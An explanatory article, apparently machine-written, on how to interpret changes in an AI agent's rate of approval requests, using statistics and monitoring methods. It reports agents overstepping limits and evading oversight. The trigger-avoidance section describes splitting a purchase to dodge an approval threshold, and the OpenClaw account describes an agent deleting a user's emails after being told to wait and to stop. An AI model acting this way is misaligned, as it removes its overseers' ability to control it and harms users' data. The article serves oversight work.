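# Reading changes in how often an AI agent asks for human approval

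## Approval requests and what can change their frequency

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. Many agents pause before some of these actions and wait for a person, the reviewer, to allow or refuse them. Each such pause is an approval request. The request rate is the number of approval requests divided by a stated count of opportunities to ask, usually the number of actions the agent took.

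In a hypothetical deployment, agents perform 10,000 actions a month. They made 1,200 approval requests in January, a request rate of 12.0%, and 570 in June, a rate of 5.7%. The agents may have learned when to ask, or someone may have changed a setting in April and forgotten about it.

Most of the public evidence on changes in how often agents ask for approval comes from coding agents, chiefly Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. This reflects where people use agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the agent actions on the company's public API.

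### One action, from proposal to answer

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug. After editing a file, the agent proposes a command to run the project's tests. Before the command runs, the software around the model checks it against a list of rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. If nothing has approved the command and the session is in Manual mode, where a person reviews most actions, the agent stops and a prompt shows a short description, the command itself and up to four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands like this; yes, and switch to an automatic mode; and no.

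The agent then waits, indefinitely if necessary. According to Anthropic's developer guide, people who build their own agents on the same software can give reviewers more options, such as editing the command before it runs or dropping the plan and sending a new instruction.

In Claude Code, a refusal without a comment normally ends the turn, but if the user adds a comment, the model receives it as the reason for the denial and continues the task another way. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they recommend that permission systems distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. An agent that interprets a refusal narrowly may propose a close variant, which adds a second request to the count.

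The answer "Don't ask again" affects approval requests the longest. For a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), it saves a rule in the project's settings, and matching commands then run without a prompt in later sessions on the same project. Choosing it once in March can therefore prevent dozens of requests in June.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares existing approval systems on six dimensions, including what the reviewer approves, how finely the system divides actions, and what triggers a request. Changing any of these three design choices can change the request rate even if the agent behaves exactly as before.

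### Requests from rules and requests from the agent

The test-suite prompt above is a rule-triggered request because the software forced it. Instructions to the model can change what it attempts, but not what Claude Code allows. An agent-initiated request happens when the agent itself decides to stop and ask. For example, OpenAI said in 2025 that it aimed for Operator, its web-browsing agent, to ask the user for confirmation before submitting a purchase or sending an email.

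A fall in rule-triggered requests means that fewer actions matched a rule that requires approval. The agent may be doing different work or wording its commands differently, or someone may have loosened the rules, so the agent may be as willing to consult people as before. A fall in agent-initiated requests is more direct evidence of a change in that willingness, though easier tasks or new instructions could also cause it. A combined count hides which kind fell, and it is easy to combine them by accident. In Anthropic's developer kit, permission prompts and the model's own questions arrive through the same function, and only the tool name distinguishes them.

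Many of an agent's own stops, besides, have nothing to do with permission. For its 2026 study Anthropic took a sample of 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, a turn being the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop. Claude itself sorted the reasons for stopping. The most common were these:

| Why Claude Code stopped itself | Share |
|---|---:|
| To offer the user a choice between approaches | 35% |
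| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials, tokens or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

Only the last row describes approval requests in the strict sense. If Claude Code no longer offered choices and otherwise behaved the same, it would stop about a third less often but make just as many approval requests.

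### Five explanations for a changed rate

Most operators hope that a change in how often an agent asks for approval reflects better judgement. Better judgement can lower the rate, as when an agent stops asking permission to run tests in a scratch folder nobody else uses, or raise it, as when an agent starts checking which of two customers named Smith should get a refund instead of guessing. Training can improve this kind of judgement. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed essential information from programming and database tasks and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated human. Reinforcement learning made a mid-sized model better both at asking and at finishing the tasks. Commercial models have also improved. Scale Labs now lists Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67 on the benchmark and GPT-6 Astra at 65.32, both above every asking score in the original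 paper.

An agent may ask for approval more or less often because its task mix (the shares of different kinds of action in its work) has changed, even if its judgement has not. It will probably make fewer requests in a month of writing documentation than in a month of deploying servers. Harder work increases requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but cautioned that it may not be stopping at the right moments. In the mathematical model of *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), giving an agent more work that it can do alone may also lead it to ask sooner, since it can continue with that work while a person answers.

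New settings can produce the largest swings in how often an agent asks a person for approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, a closed-off area that limits what a command can reach. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. With Auto-review switched on, a second AI agent reviewed them instead, approving 713 and denying 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Auto-review therefore reduced requests to people from 720 to 3. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation accurately describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". A log of everything the agent submitted for approval would still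 hold 720 entries, so counting them would miss the drop in requests to people.

Claude Code has made a similar change that affects both kinds of request. Recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. An update can also make requests more frequent. *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*, a 2026 blog post, quotes an update that makes Codex ask before every command in projects marked untrusted, unless a rule explicitly allows the command.

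A new model can change how often an agent asks for approval, even when the settings stay the same. OpenAI has said it took steps to reduce one model's tendency to take unwanted actions without permission. Switching to a model with that tendency could lower the number of requests the agent initiates, and switching to the corrected version could raise it again.

The explanation for a drop in approval requests that worries security teams most is trigger avoidance, in which an agent gets a result that a rule is meant to catch without setting off the rule. For example, if purchases above $500 require approval, the agent can split a $900 order into two $450 orders and spend the same amount without asking. If the operator then adds a rule on each day's total per supplier, the agent will ask for approval more often, even though it is behaving no worse than the week before.

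An agent can bypass an approval rule unintentionally, just by phrasing a command differently. Anthropic's documentation warns that a rule on a shell command covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". But Trębacz and colleagues observe that training an agent to complete tasks also gives it reason to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle, and they monitor Codex for attempts to game the automatic reviewer.

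The fifth explanation is habitual approval, also called rubber-stamping, in which reviewers allow requests without examining them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone does not establish carelessness, since users should approve most requests from an agent that proposes sensible actions. But in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 64% of the 203 developers surveyed said that they often approve at least one type of action without close review.

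Habitual approval lowers the request rate when tired reviewers choose "don't ask again" or switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) draws on 290 reports, 80 of which involved automatic approval. Some users had adopted it to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with the word "python", which covers almost anything a programmer could write. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and shouldn't then be read as a stable preference. Habitual approval can also raise the request rate, because a reviewer who approves a bad plan without reading it may then face many requests from the steps that follow.

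### Why the rate cannot choose between them

Any of the five causes could have reduced the invented deployment's requests from 1,200 to 570. The agents might have stopped making 630 pointless requests. Saved rules might have handled 630 routine commands, or 630 dangerous ones, without a request. Causes can also partly offset each other. If the agents began to ask 300 more useful questions while new rules removed 930 requests, the June count would still be 570.

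Anthropic had this problem with a related measure, how long Claude Code works before it stops. The longest stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The company suggested that a doubling of the user base had changed the mix of sessions, and that people had returned from the holidays to more tightly defined work projects. It could not separate the effects of these changes.

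There is no ideal rate of approval requests. A low rate is fine if the work is harmless, but alarming if the agent is guessing. In the April 2026 tests by Trinh and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14.0% of the missing pieces of information in database tasks. It solved 5.3% of those tasks, compared with 86.0% when it had all the information it needed. A high rate can also be a problem. The same researchers point out that an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand. People who receive many unimportant alerts also tend to respond less to all of them.

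Users can supervise an agent actively even when it rarely asks for approval. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users do so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have switched from approving each action to watching the agent and interrupting when needed, though harder tasks could also explain the extra interruptions.

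### Four measures beside the rate

Judging whether an agent asks for approval at the right times requires a standard for which actions a person should review. Developers' preferences are one place to start. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of the developers they surveyed wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

Recall is the share of actions needing an approval request for which the agent or its software made one. Precision is the share of requests that were needed. Trinh and colleagues apply the same two ratios to questions about missing information. The approval rate is the share of requests that reviewers allow, and the catch rate is the share of harmful requests that they refuse. Most needed requests should be approved after review, so a request can be needed without being harmful.

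Here are two possible versions of June in the invented deployment, each with 10,000 actions:

| Invented counts for June | Version A | Version B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actions that needed a request | 400 | 400 |
| Requests made | 570 | 570 |
| Requests made that were needed | 360 | 120 |
| Requests that reviewers allowed | 530 | 530 |
| Requests to do something harmful | 36 | 12 |
| Harmful requests that reviewers refused | 27 | 3 |

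Versions A and B both have a request rate of 5.7% and an approval rate of 93% (530 of 570). Recall is 90% in version A (360 of 400) and 30% in version B (120 of 400). Precision is 63% in A and 21% in B, and the catch rate is 75% in A and 25% in B.

The catch rate covers only harmful actions that reached a reviewer, so interpreting it also requires recall. If the agents attempted 40 harmful actions in each version, reviewers stopped 27 in A and 3 in B. An ordinary request log would contain only two of the table's rows, the requests made and the requests allowed, and both are the same in A and B. To fill in the other rows, someone has to examine a sample of the month's actions, including those that never produced a request, and decide which ones a person should have seen.

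## Defining the rate and ruling out chance and changed settings

In the invented deployment, approval requests fell from 12.0% to 5.7% of actions. An operator could just as reasonably measure requests per session, task, hour of work or risky action, and the rate might then have risen.

### What to divide by

Suppose that between January and June the agents moved to a faster model and to fewer, longer sessions. Both months still have 10,000 actions. The other counts could look like this:

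| Unit (all counts invented) | January | June | Requests per unit, January | Requests per unit, June |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Actions | 10,000 | 10,000 | 12.0% | 5.7% |
| Tasks | 400 | 190 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Sessions | 200 | 80 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Hours of agent work | 250 | 95 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Risky actions | 1,000 | 500 | 70% | 80% |

Requests per action have halved, but requests per task haven't changed and requests per session are up by almost a fifth. The developer who works beside the agents now answers six requests an hour instead of about five, but a manager who reads only the first row will think the agents are interrupting people less.

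The last row counts only requests on risky actions, meaning deletions, payments, messages to outsiders and changes to live systems. These requests fell from 700 in January to 400 in June. Most operators would welcome the overall change, because a larger share of the risky actions reached a reviewer in June while requests on everything else fell from 500 to 170.

The best default is to measure requests per action, because the agent or its software could have asked for approval at each one. But this rate can fall just because the agent takes more actions that rarely need approval. For example, if an agent starts reading forty files before each edit instead of ten, its request rate drops even though it asks about the same edits. Measuring requests per risky action avoids this problem and is closer to what a security team cares about, but someone has to list the risky actions and keep the list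 unchanged throughout the comparison.

Requests per session is an unreliable measure because the number of sessions depends partly on how people use the tool. According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation, Claude Code assigns a new session number when the user clears the conversation and keeps the old number when the user resumes one. A team that starts clearing conversations more often will therefore have more sessions and fewer requests in each. The session counter also goes up when someone opens the dashboard that lists running agents, unless the operator filters those launches out.

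A rate per hour can also mislead, because the recorded duration of an action includes the wait for permission. A request that sits unanswered overnight adds many hours to the denominator, so slow reviewers make the agent appear to ask less often. The operator should subtract the waiting time before calculating the rate.

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy used two units of measurement. It could not link separate requests on its public API into sessions, so it sampled individual actions, which Anthropic notes over-represents deployments with long chains of actions. A person was involved in some way in 87% of the sampled actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. For its own staff's use of Claude Code, Anthropic counted by session and found that human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. Shorter sessions would also have produced a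 fall, so interpreting that figure requires the number of actions per session.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has a feature called Auto-review that uses a small model to check actions before they run. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that about 7% of chats in this mode lead to at least one interruption. For perspective, they mention that some enterprise customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. The two percentages look comparable but aren't, because one is a share of chats and the other is a share of actions.

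The 40% is a share of actions and the 7% is a share of chats, which can each hold many actions, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Suppose that a chat has 20 actions, each with the same independent chance of interrupting the user. For 7% of chats to contain an interruption, that chance must be about 0.4% per action, because 0.9964^20 is about 0.93, the share of chats with no interruption. At 40% per action, nearly every chat would contain an interruption. On these assumptions, the rate per action would have fallen about a hundredfold.

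Even that comparison wrongly treats blocks and interruptions at Cursor as the same thing. When the reviewing model blocks an action, it returns an explanation to the agent, which can often find another way without asking anyone. Gomes and McPeak report that the model blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and it reviews only a small share of all actions. The two headline figures also cover different groups, since the 40% describes some enterprise customers and the 7% describes everyone using the feature. Cursor's data show that automated review seldom interrupts a chat, but they can't be used to calculate a percentage reduction.

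### What the log has to hold

To compute the same rate twice, six months apart, an operator needs a record of every action, including those the agent took without asking for approval. Each record needs seven pieces of information. The right-hand column shows how fully Claude Code's telemetry, the records it can export to an operator, covers each one.

| Record | Use | In Claude Code's telemetry |
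|---|---|---|
| Action | Groups similar work | Tool name; the full command only if the operator turns on extra detail |
| Effect | Shows what changed: files deleted, money spent, people contacted | Mostly success or failure; the operator must add the rest |
| Rule that fired | Separates rule-triggered from agent-initiated requests | Missing |
| Model and software version | Dates an update | Model on each model call; software version only if the operator turns it on |
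| Settings | Dates a change in what needs approval | Changes of permission mode during a session |
| Answer | Gives the approval rate | Accept or reject, and whether a person or the software decided |
| Response time | Gives a first clue to how closely reviewers look | Time spent waiting for the decision |

Claude Code labels a decision "config" when the software settled it without asking anyone. According to Anthropic's documentation, possible reasons include project settings, a company policy, the permission mode, an earlier grant in the same session, and a tool that is harmless by nature, but the log does not record which one applied. This is the log's most important omission when checking for changed settings. If someone adds a broad allow-rule in April, "config" decisions will increase from April with no reason recorded. The remedy is to keep dated copies of the settings files, including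 the local file that holds the rules developers save from prompts.

Counting requests from the answers can also give the wrong total. In an interactive terminal session, the label for "yes, and don't ask again" appears once, when the user chooses it, and later commands that match the saved rule count as "config". In sessions that a script or another program runs, those later matches are still labeled as user decisions. A team that moves work from the terminal to scripts could therefore see its apparent requests rise while its reviewers answer fewer.

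A software upgrade can also change the recorded counts. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code recorded a permission prompt that failed for technical reasons as a refusal by the user. Newer versions record it as "config". After upgrading, an operator would see fewer requests and fewer refusals even if the agents and reviewers stayed the same.

Claude Code logs changes of permission mode, so a session that starts and stays in a permissive mode produces no such record. Codex's logs cover this case. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex records the approval policy and sandbox mode at the start of every session, and marks each decision as coming from the configuration or the user. Operators of other agents can also write the active settings into the first record of each session.

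All this has to be in place before the change an operator later wants to explain. Claude Code deletes local session transcripts after 30 days by default, so an operator who relies on them and investigates in June will have no transcripts from January.

### Whether chance could explain the change

Request rates vary from month to month even when nothing has changed. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, plots each period's rate against two limits that chance alone will rarely cross. University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* describes the standard version for proportions, which sets the limits three standard deviations above and below the usual rate.

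The formula takes a few steps to derive. Score each action 1 if it leads to a request and 0 if it doesn't. If the probability of a request is p, the score has a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p). When actions are independent their variances add up, so the total for n actions has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n turns it into a rate and divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard deviation is the square root of that. For the invented deployment, with p at 12% and n at 10,000:

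√(0.12 × 0.88 / 10,000) = 0.00325, or 0.325 percentage points

Three standard deviations are 0.97 percentage points, so the limits are about 11.0% and 13.0%, or 1,103 and 1,297 requests. An unchanged process would fall outside them about once in 370 months. June's 5.7% is 19 standard deviations below January's rate.

Those limits are too narrow, though, because actions are not independent. The actions in one session share a task, a user and usually a set of saved rules, so a session that has already produced one request is likelier to produce another. Let each session have m actions, and let any two actions in the same session have a correlation of ρ. The variance of a session's total now has two parts. The m actions contribute p(1 − p) each, as before. Each action also pairs with the m − 1 others, and each of these m(m − 1) pairings adds ρp(1 − p). Together:

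mp(1 − p) + m(m − 1)ρp(1 − p) = mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Statisticians call the part in square brackets the design effect. The variance of the monthly rate is multiplied by the same amount, provided that different sessions are independent of each other. With 50 actions a session and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The standard deviation grows by a factor of √5.9 = 2.43, to 0.79 points. Three standard deviations are then 2.4 points, so the limits widen to about 9.6% and 14.4%. The month's 10,000 actions carry about as much information as 1,700 independent ones.

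A month at 10.5% would trigger an investigation under the first pair of limits but count as ordinary variation under the second.

An operator can estimate the correlation from the log by calculating each session's request rate and measuring how widely the rates vary. With 50 independent actions per session and an overall rate of 12%, the session rates would have a standard deviation of 4.6 points. If the observed standard deviation is 11.2 points, the squared ratio of the two is 5.9, which gives a correlation of 0.1. Even a correlation of 0.1 means that some sessions hardly ever produce a request while others produce one on every third or fourth action.

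Sessions of unequal length widen the limits further, because long sessions contribute many more pairs. The m in the formula then becomes the sum of the squared session lengths divided by the total number of actions. With 160 sessions of 25 actions and 40 sessions of 150, the average is still 50, but m is 100 and the limits are about 8.8% and 15.2%.

Whole months can also differ, as when a team goes on holiday or a large project starts, and correlation within sessions doesn't account for these differences. The problem grows with volume because the standard formula narrows the limits as n rises, while the ordinary differences between months stay as large as they were. Anhoej, in *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups*, treats unnaturally tight limits as a warning sign. In an example from Minitab's *Overdispersion and underdispersion*, groups of about 2,500 observations are large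 enough for the standard chart to raise false alarms, and the invented deployment has four times as many observations a month.

The statistician David Laney devised a chart with limits based on the observed variation. He divides the average change from one period to the next by 1.128 to estimate a standard deviation, then uses that estimate to widen the limits. Laney notes that the new chart is identical to the old one when chance at the level of single actions is the only source of variation.

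Suppose the six months before January in the invented deployment had rates of 10.9%, 12.6%, 11.8%, 13.2%, 11.4% and 12.1%, an average of 12.0%. The standard chart would have flagged two of those months. The changes from month to month average 1.28 points, and dividing by 1.128 gives a standard deviation of 1.13. With this standard deviation, the limits are about 8.6% and 15.4%, and all six months fall within them. Six months is little data for such an estimate, so an operator with weekly figures should use them.

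June's 5.7% is below all of these limits, so chance does not explain it. With equal sessions of 50 actions, it would fall within the limits only if the correlation within sessions exceeded 0.83, which would mean that nearly every session consisted entirely of requests or entirely of actions without one. If June's sessions had 125 actions each, as in the table of denominators, the lower limit would still be 8.4%.

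A weekly chart can also help identify the cause. A gradual decline from February to June could have many causes, but if the rate drops in the second week of April and stays down, someone probably changed something that week. With about 2,500 actions a week and the same clustering, the limits are roughly 7.3% and 16.7%, so a rate of 5.7% would still fall outside them.

### Allow-rules, bypass modes and new defaults

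Changed settings are the easiest explanation to check, and in 2026 settings changed for many Claude Code users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, which lets matching commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about a percentage point a week. About 62% had either used bypass mode, which turns off nearly all prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

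The first two figures are shares of users and the third is a share of sessions, so a developer who opens ten sessions a day counts once in the first two and ten times in the third. The 62% includes anyone who has done either thing even once. None of the three gives the share of actions that ran without a prompt, which an operator needs to explain a request rate.

Many of the allow-rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node, which permits nearly as much. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with allow-rules.

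How long an approval lasts depends on the kind of action, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. "Don't ask again" is permanent for websites and shell commands, but for file edits it lasts only until the session ends, so those prompts return in the next session.

If the invented agents ran their tests 300 times a month and every run had caused a prompt, a single saved rule would lower the rate from 12.0% to 9.0%, even though the agents would still run the tests just as often. Reviewers who have stopped reading the prompts also create such rules, which lower the count in the same way.

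A session in bypass mode lowers the overall rate because it adds all its actions to the denominator and almost no requests to the numerator. If actions in the remaining sessions still lead to requests 12% of the time, the overall rate is 12% multiplied by the share of actions outside bypass mode. Moving a quarter of the actions into bypass mode gives a rate of 9.0%, and moving 52.5% of them gives 5.7%, enough to explain the invented deployment's entire fall.

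The quarter of sessions in bypass mode may contain far more than a quarter of the actions, because people have good reason to choose that mode for long jobs they don't want to watch. If those sessions were three times as long as the others, 25% of sessions would contain half of all actions, and the overall rate would be 6.0%. The developers who switch may also be those whose work caused the most prompts. If so, the rate would fall in the remaining sessions too.

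The third change was to the default mode. Anthropic first released auto mode as an option for people who wanted fewer prompts. At that time, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, every file write and shell command required approval by default. On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of the company's individual and team plans. On October 22, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, from version 2.1.283 of the software.

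So a developer who had never touched the settings could go from a prompt on most commands to hardly any by installing an update. When auto mode's reviewing model blocks an action, however, Claude usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user directly. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. A rise in requests under auto mode may therefore mean that the reviewing model is blocking more actions.

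Auto mode also changes how existing rules work. While auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores allow-rules broad enough to permit arbitrary programs, such as one for every Python command. It applies them again when the user leaves auto mode. A developer with such a rule who switches from Manual mode to auto mode will get fewer prompts and more checking, but the request rate reflects only the drop in prompts.

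Requests triggered by explicit ask-rules stay comparable through most of these changes. An ask-rule tells the software always to stop and ask, and no permission mode, including bypass mode, auto-approves a tool that matches one. If an operator writes ask-rules for a few important kinds of action and never edits them, the share of those actions that reach a person should stay constant. A change in how often the requests occur then reflects how often the agents attempt the actions, or how they word their commands. Some other settings distort the comparison in less obvious ways. One mode, meant for automated scripts, refuses every action that would have caused a prompt, so a team that adopts it can get a request rate close to zero while its agents fail at half their work.

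### Replaying January under June's settings

A list of changed settings shows that they could have lowered the rate. To find out by how much, an operator can run the January actions from the log through the June rules, without executing them, and count how many would have stopped for approval. In the invented deployment, a count close to 1,200 would mean the rules did not cause the fall, while a count close to 570 would mean they explain nearly all of it. If the count is in between, the agents' tasks or behaviour must account for the rest of the fall.

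The replay works well for fixed rules, because the same command always gets the same result, but a reviewing model is less predictable. While testing theirs, Gomes and McPeak found cases that it might allow six times and block four, usually because the policy was too vague. An operator who replays actions through such a model should run each one several times and average the results.

Running the replay in the other direction as well, with June's actions under January's rules, can give a different answer because the effect of the settings depends on the work the agents were doing. For example, a rule that allows all test commands removes few requests in a month with few tests and hundreds in a month with many. Reporting both answers is more honest than reporting only the larger.

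Neither direction covers requests the agent initiates itself, because no rule produces them. A better method for those is to keep a small share of sessions on January's model, instructions and settings, randomly assign new tasks to them, and compare them with the rest. The model has to stay fixed along with the settings because models differ in how readily they request approval.

### An approval requirement that existed only in the conversation

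In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on the user's own computer, to look through her email inbox. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue says she told it to suggest what it would archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails anyway.

Willison describes screenshots in which Yue asks the agent at 6:00 in the evening what it is doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, and at 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop. The agent kept running commands, including one with a note about looping until everything old was gone. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

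Goldman (2026) reported in the Fortune article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary to make room. The summary left out the instruction to wait.

Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman says the agents deleted the entire inbox. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident record with an AI-written summary, reports the loss of hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* reports only an attempt to delete them. The explanation is also Yue's own, and she did not regard it as complete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that when someone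 suspected other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all of those she could find beforehand but might have missed something.

If her account is right, the agent stopped waiting for approval and began acting without it partway through a session, although nobody had changed its settings or model. Its weeks of good behaviour on the test inbox were poor evidence of how it would behave on the real one, because the test inbox was too small to fill its memory. Replaying the rules would not have revealed the change, because the software had no rule to replay.

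A monthly control chart could miss a case like this. Suppose one session in the invented deployment deleted 200 emails without asking, when it should have asked before each deletion. The month would have 1,000 requests instead of 1,200, a rate of 10.0%, which is inside the limits of 9.6% and 14.4%. An operator is more likely to catch the problem in the log. Claude Code, for example, records each compaction, so an operator can compare the request rate before and after compaction within the same sessions, starting with those in which the requests stop altogether.

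The comparison has to account for differences in the work, since agents may do different things late in a long session than early on. But for actions as serious as deleting someone's email, an operator doesn't need to wait for the statistics. They can put the approval requirement into an ask-rule, which the software enforces whether or not the instruction is still in the model's context.

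## Separating a change in tasks from a change in behaviour

Once an operator has ruled out chance and changes in settings, the next step is to find out how much of the change comes from the agents doing different work. Demographers face the same problem when they compare death rates. A town of retired people can have a higher death rate than a town of students even if its death rate is lower at every age. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) begins its history of the usual remedy in January 1844, when an actuary named Neison objected to a comparison of districts by their average age at death. He calculated what each district's average would have been if its people had the same mix of ages as London's. This method, called direct standardisation, applies each group's own rates to one shared population. An operator can use it for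 agents by replacing ages with types of action and deaths with approval requests.

We can try this on the invented deployment by sorting all 10,000 actions into routine ones, such as reading files and running tests, and consequential ones, which change something other people rely on. This sorting doesn't use the earlier count of risky actions.

| Invented counts | January actions | January requests | June actions | June requests |
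|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Routine | 8,000 | 400 (5%) | 9,000 | 270 (3%) |
| Consequential | 2,000 | 800 (40%) | 1,000 | 300 (30%) |
| All | 10,000 | 1,200 (12.0%) | 10,000 | 570 (5.7%) |

The agents did half as much consequential work in June, and they also asked for approval less often on both types of work. Applying June's rates to January's mix of work removes the effect of the change in tasks and gives a rate of 8.4% (80% of 3% plus 20% of 30%). So with January's mix, the rate would have fallen 3.6 points, from 12.0% to 8.4%.

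But the operator could just as well use June's mix as the standard. January's rates applied to June's mix give 8.5%, and the fall from there to 5.7% is only 2.8 points. The answers differ because the biggest drop, ten points on consequential actions, applies to 20% of the work in January's mix and 10% in June's.

### The Kitagawa decomposition

In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa proposed a way to avoid choosing between the two populations, which is to use the average of both:

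change in rate = Σ (change in share × average rate) + Σ (change in rate × average share)

Σ means adding over all the types, and each average is the midpoint of the January and June values. The left sum is the effect of the task mix, and the right sum is the effect of behaviour within types.

| Type (invented) | Task mix | Behaviour within types |
|---|---:|---:|
| Routine | +10 points × 4% = +0.4 | −2 points × 85% = −1.7 |
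| Consequential | −10 points × 35% = −3.5 | −10 points × 15% = −1.5 |
| Total | −3.1 | −3.2 |

Of the 6.3-point fall, 3.1 points come from the task mix and 3.2 from behaviour within types. The two parts always add up exactly. A type with share s and rate r contributes s × r to the overall rate, and if 0 stands for January and 1 for June, then

(s₁ − s₀)(r₀ + r₁)/2 + (r₁ − r₀)(s₀ + s₁)/2 = s₁r₁ − s₀r₀

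because the products that combine one month's share with the other month's rate cancel.

With only two types of task, the effect of the change in task mix is the share of work that moved multiplied by the gap between the two types' average request rates. Here that is 10% × (35% − 4%) = 3.1 percentage points. A shift between two types with similar request rates therefore has little effect on the overall request rate, however large the shift is.

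The other part, labelled "behaviour", includes anything that changed the rate within a task type, even causes outside the agent, such as a looser rule that the operator has not found. It also combines rule-triggered and agent-initiated requests, so an operator whose log separates them should run the calculation once for each.

*Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* (Das Gupta, 1993), a manual for the US Census Bureau, explains why the averages are worth computing. The American birth rate fell by 3.536 per 1,000 people between 1940 and 1988. With 1940 as the standard throughout, changes in the birth rates of each age and sex group account for 2.940 of the fall, and changes in the size of the groups account for 0.620. These sum to 3.560, which is 0.024 more than the actual fall. Averaging gives 2.928 and 0.608, which sum to 3.536.

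In the invented deployment, using January as the standard throughout gives 3.6 points for behaviour and 3.5 for the task mix, which together exceed the total change by 0.8 points. Some researchers report this overlap as a separate interaction term. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) does so in its main results and gives Kitagawa's two-part version in an appendix. An operator who needs a single figure for behaviour can use 3.2 points, but should add that other reasonable weights give figures from 2.8 to 3.6.

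Monthly data can narrow that range. *Same mortality change, different life expectancy change* (2026), which adapts the method to life expectancy, calculates the effects one year at a time and adds them up. Suppose the invented deployment's task mix shifted in March and its request rates within task types fell in May. Adding up the monthly effects gives 3.5 points for the task mix and 2.8 for behaviour, because by May there was less consequential work left for the lower rates to affect. If the rates had fallen first, the figures would be 2.7 and 3.6.

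### A falling total when both rates rise

The overall rate can move in the opposite direction from behaviour. Suppose that in June the invented agents had asked for approval on 6% of routine actions instead of 5%, and on 42% of consequential actions instead of 40%, while consequential work shrank from 20% of the total to 5%. The overall rate would have fallen from 12% to 7.8%, even though the agents asked more often about both kinds of action.

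The overall rate would then be 95% of 6% plus 5% of 42%, or 7.8%. That is 4.2 points below January's 12.0%, although the agents asked more often about both types. In Kitagawa's formula, behaviour adds 1.1 points and the task mix removes 5.3. A manager looking only at the total would probably conclude that the agents had become more independent, when they had become slightly more cautious.

Statisticians often call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *Happy Birthday?* (2026) gives a real example, comparing dating applications before and after the recipient's birthday. For male recipients, a smaller share of applications led to the stage before a relationship after the birthday. A change in the applicants' relative ages more than explains the decline, and the success rate within a given type of applicant rose on average.

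### How much the work changes in practice

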